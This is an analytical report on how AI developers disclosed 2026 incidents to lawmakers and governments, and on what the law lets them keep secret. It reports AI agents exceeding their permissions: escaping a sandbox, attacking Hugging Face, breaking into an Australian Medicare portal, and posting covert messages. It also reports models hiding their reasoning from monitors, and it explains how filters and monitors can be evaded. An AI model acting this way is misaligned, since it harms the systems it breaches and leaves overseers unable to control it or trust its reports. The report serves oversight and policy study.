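Because METR and Redwood had published their terms, senators knew what to ask about. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat from Connecticut, asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. He also pointed out that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently left by OpenAI's agents over several weeks. He asked when the safety committee of OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's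 recommendations. Meeting minutes can settle both questions, as they can the dispute over the 2022 approvals. He requested answers by 24 September.

The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Hawley was better placed to press for answers than Casar, whose party was in the minority. OpenAI had no obligation to meet the requests in a letter from House Democrats, though California's reporting rules do create duties to the state.

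International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes Hawley's charge that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. OpenAI says that one team saw the message board in May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise it existed. Casar had written that the tests simply continued, but OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had paused a number of them after that incident, before approving a restart on 7 July.

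If OpenAI's account is right, the company looks more disorganised than deceitful. A senior executive who was asked on 6 July whether agents were secretly communicating might have honestly said no because nobody had told them otherwise. Honest answers from executives are therefore not enough, and a senator also needs to ask what staff must report, to whom, and how quickly.

OpenAI responded to press coverage of Hawley's and Van Hollen's requests much as it had responded to Casar. A spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". That is a fair reply to questions the report answers, but Van Hollen had asked for federal agencies to have access so that they wouldn't have to depend on the company's reports.

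### Warnings from unnamed staff

Employees can tell an overseer what a company leaves out of its reports. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models could do and what people could control. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

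OpenAI told Axios that it had introduced new safety rules that might delay its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security. In the reported responses, neither company disputed the claim about misleading explanations or said how common such explanations were.

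Casar responded that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.

The article's two dozen sources are weak evidence of what most staff at the two companies believe. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them (an invented figure), the sources would be about a quarter of one percent of staff, and a reporter looking for worried people will find them at most large companies. Some of the sources may also have been repeating what they heard from the same colleague. The article is better evidence that particular things happened. One person who watched a model give a false explanation is enough to establish that it did, if she is telling the truth and understood what she saw, but readers can't judge either without knowing who she is.

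Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI staffer who had earlier told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI's own account, which includes unauthorised messages and internet access in May, supports at least part of this claim.

The claim about misleading explanations matters for what OpenAI told Congress because OpenAI's new alerts depend largely on monitors that read the models' reasoning. If a model hides its reasoning, the monitor may never raise the alert that starts the 30-minute clock. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI itself had disclosed that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable". A legislator can ask OpenAI how often its monitors miss concealed reasoning, and how it measured that, without first deciding whether to believe Axios's sources.

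Congress could learn more from the employees than newspaper readers can. Committee staff could interview them in private, confirm what jobs they held, and ask each one what she saw herself and which document would prove it. The committee could then request that document from the company without revealing who had mentioned it, ideally as part of a larger request, since a very specific one might identify her. Public testimony would let the companies answer their critics directly, but few current employees would risk it. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made his criticisms under his own name in September, when he announced his resignation.

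## OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government

In its letter to members of Congress on 31 August 2026, OpenAI mentioned training and evaluation activities in May and June without describing them. By then it had known for nearly three weeks that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected. That is a more respectable reason for silence than fear of a hasty law or a wish to protect sales, but people with bad news can nearly always give it, because the facts are nearly always incomplete.

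### The breach and the email

OpenAI asked an experimental model that it used only internally how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and then took steps that nobody had authorised, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

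Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up totals for the national health insurance scheme. It sent commands to the server through the public page, without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

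OpenAI later said the model had accessed source code, internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials, which are things like passwords and access keys. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read any individual's records, and Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that handle personal claims. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI's models also got into systems at three other Australian bodies, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI says the models did not reach individual crime or medical records at those bodies, or survey answers that could identify anyone.

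OpenAI discovered all this while checking old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, but nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. After the weekend, the agency's security staff tested the flaw, confirmed it on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach on 19 September. He told the public on 24 September, after a phone call with Sam Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way.

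OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese responded by saying the company had been constructive and open since the breach came out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reports that both companies declined to attend the Senate hearing because the invitations had come too late. Five days after the hearing, Kwon appeared before a different parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

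### Why OpenAI waited, and why it wrote to an inbox

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", Information Age reports. When a member asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to talk to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

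The second explanation accounts for OpenAI's choice of inbox, which mattered because Services Australia keeps that address for members of the public who come across a flaw in its systems, whereas OpenAI's own model had used this flaw to break in. The email said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, and that the model had read internal files. But it presented the matter as a security vulnerability, and a reader had to get past the opening to see that OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model. The agency handled the report as a vulnerability too. Its staff first checked whether the flaw was real, then rated the impact "low".

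Shortly before it wrote to Australia, OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, its term for AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the statement, which OpenAI made after Reuters published a story about a different incident. The lack of a standard may explain some confusion over the form of a notice, but hardly four weeks of silence, since anyone whose server has been broken into would want to be told promptly.

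Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering information that exposed it to public anger, and the government said it would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. But his answer also makes the delay worse. If the government had no other way to find out, it was in the same position for those four weeks as if OpenAI had decided never to tell it.

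### What OpenAI could learn by waiting

Early notice can do harm if it is a false alarm. OpenAI was searching the records of billions of runs, and a search that large will flag many innocent events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 2,000 possible break-ins and 100 are real. If the company writes to every organisation at once, 95 percent of its letters will be wrong, and security staff will soon stop reading them. A developer should therefore confirm a break-in before reporting it. That usually takes much less time than working out everything the model did, and OpenAI seems to have done it by 12 August.

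An early notice can also mislead by presenting a first impression as a result. OpenAI's late notice did the same, despite the extra month before it was sent. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed credentials. Anews reports that less than three weeks later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had accessed credentials.

By then, officials had repeated the reassurance in a note prepared on 18 September for Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia. They wrote that there was "no evidence" of anyone reading, changing or deleting patient records, personal information, credentials or data. OpenAI had never claimed that no data were accessed, and its email described the model reading files. The officials may have meant only personal data, but their note was still milder than OpenAI's email, which was itself too mild.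 This could have happened without anyone lying. "No evidence" sounds like a finding, and a reader who doesn't know how much of the record has been searched can't tell how little it may mean.

A more basic problem with waiting for the facts is that OpenAI could not have established them all alone, however long it waited. It had a record of what its model did, but Services Australia knew what was on the server, which other systems it connected to, and what its logs contained. By Gallagher's account, the government felt sure of what the model had done only after OpenAI went through the technical details with officials on 22 September. If OpenAI had called in August, the two sides could have held that briefing a month earlier.

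The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. For about the first 54 days, apparently nobody knew about the break-in. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but the agency didn't, and for the last five the agency had the email. While only OpenAI knew, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. If the chance of that was 1 percent a day (an invented figure), the chance over those 29 days was about 25 percent. An attacker would have found mostly dull statistics, so the expected harm was probably small. But OpenAI could not have been sure of that in August, because it couldn't know everything that could be reached from the server.

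The delay took away other options as well. An agency that hears early can preserve its logs before it routinely deletes them, warn other departments that run similar websites, and press the developer for details while the staff involved still remember what happened. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI how often its models reached the internet without permission, and the answer they received on 31 August could have included the Australian case but didn't.

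A developer has good reason to delay notice while it gathers more facts if it can find them by itself, if they would change what the recipient ought to do, and if the recipient can do nothing useful in the meantime. OpenAI could have used this defence for the time it took to confirm the breach, but not after that, because the agency could switch off the portal without knowing the model's motives or the full list of files.

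### A notice in stages

A developer can break bad news in stages, as the American Medical Association lets doctors do, by saying at once what it knows, what it doesn't know, and when it will write again. OpenAI could have sent something like this on 13 August, assuming it knew by then roughly what it wrote in September:

"Early on 19 June, your time, one of our AI models broke into the server behind your Medicare statistics page. Nobody told it to. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public page without a password, so other people could do the same. We suggest taking the page offline today. We'll give the technical details by phone to whoever you name.

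"We know the model read some internal files. We haven't found patient records or passwords among them, but we're still going through the record of what it did, so please don't treat that as a finding. We can't see what else your server connects to. Please keep your logs, because they may show things that ours don't.

"We have also phoned the Australian Signals Directorate and the minister's office. We'll write again by Monday, and then every week until we've finished, even if we have nothing new to report. If anything in this letter turns out to be wrong, we'll begin the next one with the correction."

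The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, heard about the breach from Services Australia on 15 September. When OpenAI found the credentials in its review, it could have sent a second letter that began, "We told you on 13 August that we had found no passwords among the files. We have now found some. Please change them all." An agency can act on that within the hour, but it is less likely to act on a corrected detail in a long public apology.

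This could still have led to misunderstanding. People remember the first version of a story, and each official who passes it on may drop the warning that it is provisional, much as the note to Gallagher left out part of OpenAI's description. A developer could also send a vague first letter and then treat its duty as done. Promising a date for the next letter helps with both problems, because the recipient will notice if it doesn't arrive, and the developer can use it to correct the first.

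A developer can notify a government privately before it tells the public. Publicly describing the flaw while it was still open would have invited attacks on the portal, so OpenAI and the agency had good reason to keep quiet until the portal was offline. That reason was much weaker after 15 September.

### The government's own delay

The released messages show Australian officials behaving somewhat as OpenAI had. Garrett McDonald, head of information security at Services Australia, wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The next day, a member of Gallagher's staff asked him whether Australia's AI Safety Institute knew. He said no, explaining that his team had been making sure it had the incident "nailed down". The staffer suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

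McDonald had a much better excuse than OpenAI, because he had known for only about a week and his team had already closed the portal. But he, too, was waiting for certainty while a body with relevant expertise had not been told. The public also has a claim to this information, since voters and members of parliament oversee ministers. They learned how the government had handled the email only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents.

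Even Albanese was still guessing at some of the facts when he made his announcement. He said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the model's interest in spending on medicines. OpenAI later said the model was working on a research task during internal training and evaluation, and its account does not suggest any commercial reason.

### After the hearing

The government set up a task force on the breach, and its agencies began a rapid review. At the time of the hearing, the government was considering a rule that would make companies report AI-related cyber incidents, and by late November it was planning a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. OpenAI has also promised to set up its own Australian task force, with independent experts, to recommend how developers and governments should coordinate.

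Until a law exists, Australia depends on what companies choose to report. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. He told the committee that, the week before, the company had warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, thanks to alarms that go off when a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. If that is accurate, it is much faster than 29 days, though most of the improvement came after a public scandal and nobody has reported an outside check of the figure.

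By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day on AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records. The review goes back to November 2025, so more notices may follow. A member of Gallagher's staff, drawing on news reports, summarised OpenAI's published timetable as making incidents "ready for disclosure" public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. OpenAI judges when an incident is ready, so under this timetable the Medicare breach could have gone most of August before being classed as ready. A deadline that ran from the day the company confirmed unauthorised access would be harder to extend.

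Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said that if it found any, it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Two days later, Anthropic told American officials about the incidents on US government websites that Amodei had not mentioned at his September gathering with Trump. The company explained that it had briefed them once its reviews were complete. Kwon had just told the Australian committee that a similar reason was not good enough.

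## Secrecy the law allows: redacted reports and confidential briefings

If Australia makes AI companies report their incidents, its lawmakers will have to decide who may read the reports. California has already faced this decision with SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a good deal about safety but lets them redact some passages, and they send other information to the state in confidence. An expert who leaves something out under a rule like this isn't deceiving a legislator who knows the rule, but the legislator still can't tell whether the expert is keeping a secret from attackers or hiding a failure.

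### What attackers could use

A filter that stops a chatbot from helping to make a biological weapon has to recognise dangerous requests. Someone with a copy of the filter could rephrase his request on his own computer until it got through, and the developer would not see his failed attempts. If he had a list of requests that had already got through, he would not need to experiment. Some monitoring may also work less well if the monitored model can learn about it.

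The usual counterargument comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protecting. Engineers still follow this principle because descriptions leak and because outsiders who can examine a design often find faults that its makers missed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought certain vulnerabilities in one of its agents were "useless" to an attacker. Researchers then combined them with a known technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Before that attack, the engineers could have sincerely told an overseer that the vulnerabilities were harmless.

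The principle doesn't fully apply to AI filters, because they have no key that a developer can change in a minute. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for the biology filter on its model Fable 5. If the details of a filter leaked, attackers might have weeks to use them, so secrecy protects people for a while. But an overseer shouldn't have much confidence in a filter that would fail once its details became known.

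Hiding how a safeguard works is also different from hiding how well it works. An attacker who learns that a filter misses one dangerous request in twenty knows that it is worth trying to get past, but not which requests to try. He could find out nearly as much by making a few attempts. The expert who refused to give her monitor's miss rate in a public hearing therefore had a weak case. She would have had a stronger case for withholding the fact that most of the missed cases spread a forbidden action over many small steps, because that suggests how to evade the monitor. A developer can publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to someone who can keep it secret. If the rate is bad enough to attract attackers, the developer may need to fix the safeguard before publishing the rate, but it can still tell an overseer in private.

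### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that involves certain kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

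When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that removed a promise to pause would therefore have to justify the removal, but could do so afterwards.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The statute therefore requires a form of second-order publicity. A reader who sees "We have removed two paragraphs on how the filter recognises disguised requests, because attackers could use them" knows roughly what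 is missing and can ask someone else to check it.

The law doesn't assign anyone to check redactions. A developer has to keep the unredacted text but doesn't have to send it to anybody. Its framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to use any. A developer can't redact a miss rate because it is embarrassing, but it could remove the figure as a trade secret, since competitors can learn something from it. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the penalty, and would also need some reason to suspect the redaction.

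SB 53 deals with softening more directly. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban could cover what a company's witness tells a legislator, because it isn't limited to published documents. If the witness says that a monitor against catastrophic misuse catches "most" attempts, knowing that the word will mislead the legislator, the company might be breaking the law.

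The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects an engineer who sincerely and reasonably overrates her monitor, as it probably should. The ban also doesn't cover a witness who leaves the monitor out of her testimony, unless the omission makes something else she says misleading.

California relies on confidential reports to learn about models that companies use only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials who need the information may read the summary, and the public can't obtain it under the state's open-records law. The reporting law lets officials pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, but that clause doesn't mention these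 summaries. A legislator voting on a bill about internal models may therefore be unable to read the state's main source of information on them. The developer writes the summary, and the law doesn't require the officials who read it to have the expertise to question it.

Employees are another check. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The staff must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and others have to rely on an older whistleblower law. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors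 at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director accused in it. With such a channel in 2022, OpenAI staff could have told the outside directors about a skipped safety review without going through Altman.

### An attack that the state might not have heard about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But few incidents qualify, and even the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

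KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. By KQED's account, the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The text is a little less clear than that, because it also covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if nobody gets hurt. The exception for tests applies only to those "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. Someone could therefore argue that the law applied, but they would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as bypassed its restrictions, and that catastrophe had become materially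 more likely. OpenAI would judge both questions first, and if it decided that the incident didn't qualify, the state might never learn that there had been any doubt about whether the law applied.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought regulating only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". SB 53 carries a similar danger, because a legislator who knows that California has a law on reporting AI incidents could easily assume that the state would hear about an attack on another company.

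Newton (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes, but other developers may have had escapes they didn't disclose. Overseers who judge companies by the number of incidents they hear about will penalise the companies that report them.

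Casar complained that OpenAI didn't say in its letter to Congress whether it had told law enforcement about the attack. KQED also reports that an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If that was true, no security concern can explain why OpenAI left it out of the letter.

A broader definition would have helped with the breach in Australia too. OpenAI's security team had written up the break-in by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. But under SB 53, that report would have gone to California. To protect people outside a developer's home state, a law must also require someone to pass the warning on to them.

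### Who may read the full version in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a stricter rule on redactions. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the state's attorney general and homeland security officials read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers would also have had to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law, though developers still have only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

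The June 2025 version shows that a law can let developers withhold information from the public without letting them withhold it from the state. Even if officials seldom ask for the full text, a developer that knows they might ask has less reason to redact something merely because it looks bad.

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Its AI Act requires officials and others who help apply the rules to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information, and to request only what they strictly need. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary. The Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it.

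Confidentiality lets the Office ask questions that a developer could not safely answer in public. On 24 August, it formally asked leading developers about their security practices, according to Wright (2026, *AI Round-Up*), and full answers would be useful to anyone planning to steal a model.

The European rules do well on second-order publicity, because anyone can look up who is allowed to see what. They also come closer than California's to showing everything to an independent expert. However, the Office's small evaluation unit may not have time to read every document it has a right to read. A member of the European Parliament who can't read the reports could at least ask how many the Office has examined closely, and how often it found a redaction in the public version unjustified.

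### What governments keep back

Governments keep secrets about AI safety too. When the Government Accountability Office got attack plans out of four chatbots, which it labelled platforms A to D, it withheld its prompts, the recipes for the attacks and the name of the chatbot that produced each plan. It also left out where one plan placed a vehicle bomb, so that nobody could use the report as a blueprint, Homeland Security News Wire reports. But it described the general kinds of trick its investigators used and published the result that mattered most to legislators, that every platform's safeguards had failed.

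A senator who reads the report can't tell which company produced which plan, because the names are withheld. But the GAO had run too few tests to compare the companies, so naming them might have misled readers. Withholding the prompts from the companies would be harder to justify, since they are the ones who can fix the fault. OpenAI evidently had the prompts given to ChatGPT, but Anthropic was still asking for more detail.

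The GAO does well on second-order publicity because it said what it was withholding and why. Its own investigators are experts who saw everything, and they are independent because the GAO works for Congress and doesn't sell AI. The outside specialists it consulted judged whether the plans would work, which is a different question from whether the prompts were a fair test. Hassan's committee could have someone review the prompts in private.

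The US government never published the finished report on an earlier study, reportedly because of political pressure. In late 2024, the standards agency NIST ran an exercise in which people attacked several AI systems. They found 139 new ways around safeguards, according to The Decoder. Meta's model Llama, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in certain languages.

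Officials could have had good reasons to withhold the 139 methods, at least until the companies had fixed the faults. Those reasons don't justify withholding the number of methods, or the finding that some categories in NIST's guidance on AI risk were too vague to use. That finding would have helped any company or legislator relying on the guidance, and it couldn't help an attacker. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some developers may have learned about faults that Congress didn't learn about. If the reports of political pressure are right, officials were also applying a rule they couldn't have defended openly.

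Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government tester can publish bad news quickly. Wright reports that during its cyber tests of 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute published an account on 4 August, naming the models and giving the count for each.

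The US executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking, which has a stronger claim to secrecy. A test of whether a model could help build a weapon has to include some knowledge of how to build one, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But these reasons don't justify hiding which dangers the government tests for, who sets the pass mark or what happens to a model that fails. Legislators could also learn the results without the questions becoming public, because Congress has committees that hear classified evidence.

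So far, the US government has been least open about these rules. That June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Altman wrote to his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Hashim was glad that the government had acted, but noted that it had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release. Without one, an overseer in Congress couldn't have checked whether officials were making these decisions fairly. The government reportedly wanted the delay partly so that it could finish building its testing system.

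The Commerce Department had also announced on 5 May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it new models to test before deployment. Six days later the details had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department could keep test results secret while still publishing what it had agreed to test.

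### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-release testing also misses models that a company never releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model, and the model that broke into the Medicare website was one that OpenAI used only internally. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* made this point about the summer's incidents and predicted that governments would eventually control internal research too.

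Anthropic has an internal model called Model 2 that it doesn't plan to release. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it hasn't gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only once the developer makes it available to outsiders for ordinary use. Until then, California may learn about the model only from the confidential summaries.

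Companies can partly close this gap by volunteering access. teiss reports that Anthropic has given government testers access to unreleased models and detailed documentation. But a company can volunteer one model and withhold another, and an overseer who hears that "the government tests our unreleased models" may think it tests all of them. The overseer should ask how many models the company uses internally and how many of those have been tested by someone outside the company.

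### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a failure that no law had clearly required the company to make public. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors judge the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have shown what the filters missed.

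Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them too loosely to stop even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those months. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised the real risk.

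That is probably right, but the search was weakest in the red-teaming transcripts, where a malicious red-teamer would have been hardest to spot because asking for dangerous information was part of the job. If the 30 transcripts were all harmless, Anthropic can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were concerning. An overseer could reasonably ask Anthropic to read the other 348 and to say how often Sonnet 5 catches a dangerous conversation in a test. If there were only one dangerous conversation and Sonnet 5 catches nine in ten, it would still have a 10 percent chance of missing it.

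When Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, the filters were still off. The report rated the risk as very low and, as Anthropic later admitted, did not cover the contractors' platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the company found the problem after February and raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons to low but not negligible. In August it also corrected the February rating. Anyone who relied on the February report therefore had the wrong rating for about six months, including roughly four months after the company had fixed the problem.

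Neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions Anthropic telling a government or any other overseer before August. Publishing the lapse while the filters were off would have invited attacks, but that reason for secrecy ended in April. Anthropic says it disclosed the lapse partly so that other developers would check for the same fault, which they could have started doing in the spring. A short confidential notice to government testers would have been enough, and Anthropic could have sent it before finishing its search of the transcripts.

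SB 53 would probably excuse the February rating as an honest mistake. It doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a risk report after learning that the report was wrong, and even for incident reports it only permits an amended version. Boeing's training regulators relied on a description of MCAS that had once been accurate, and readers of Anthropic's February report relied on a rating that Anthropic believed when it published it. Both companies owed the people relying on them a correction once they learned that the information was wrong.

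Outside review might have helped, depending on what the reviewers could see. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic publicly stated its grounds for redaction, showed the whole report to METR, an independent expert reviewer, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. But METR (2026) reviewed only one section of the February report, on the risk of models automating AI research. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. He thought it should at least request one next time.

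Anthropic published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, written by one of its own models, Mythos 5. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code. Its review found the section largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but its own product isn't an independent expert, and readers still don't know what the incident was.

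A reviewer who read the whole February report would still have missed the lapse, because it wasn't in the report. To find it, she would have needed to ask which traffic the filters didn't cover and check the answer against the company's systems. METR has this kind of access for its investigation of Anthropic's cyber incidents. According to Anthropic, the agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it.

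Webull reports that Anthropic's policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, but also lets it divide an unredacted review among several outside reviewers. Dividing the work makes sense when one reviewer knows biology and another knows computer security. But one might confirm that the filters work and another that contractors have access to the models, without either learning that the contractors' access bypasses the filters.
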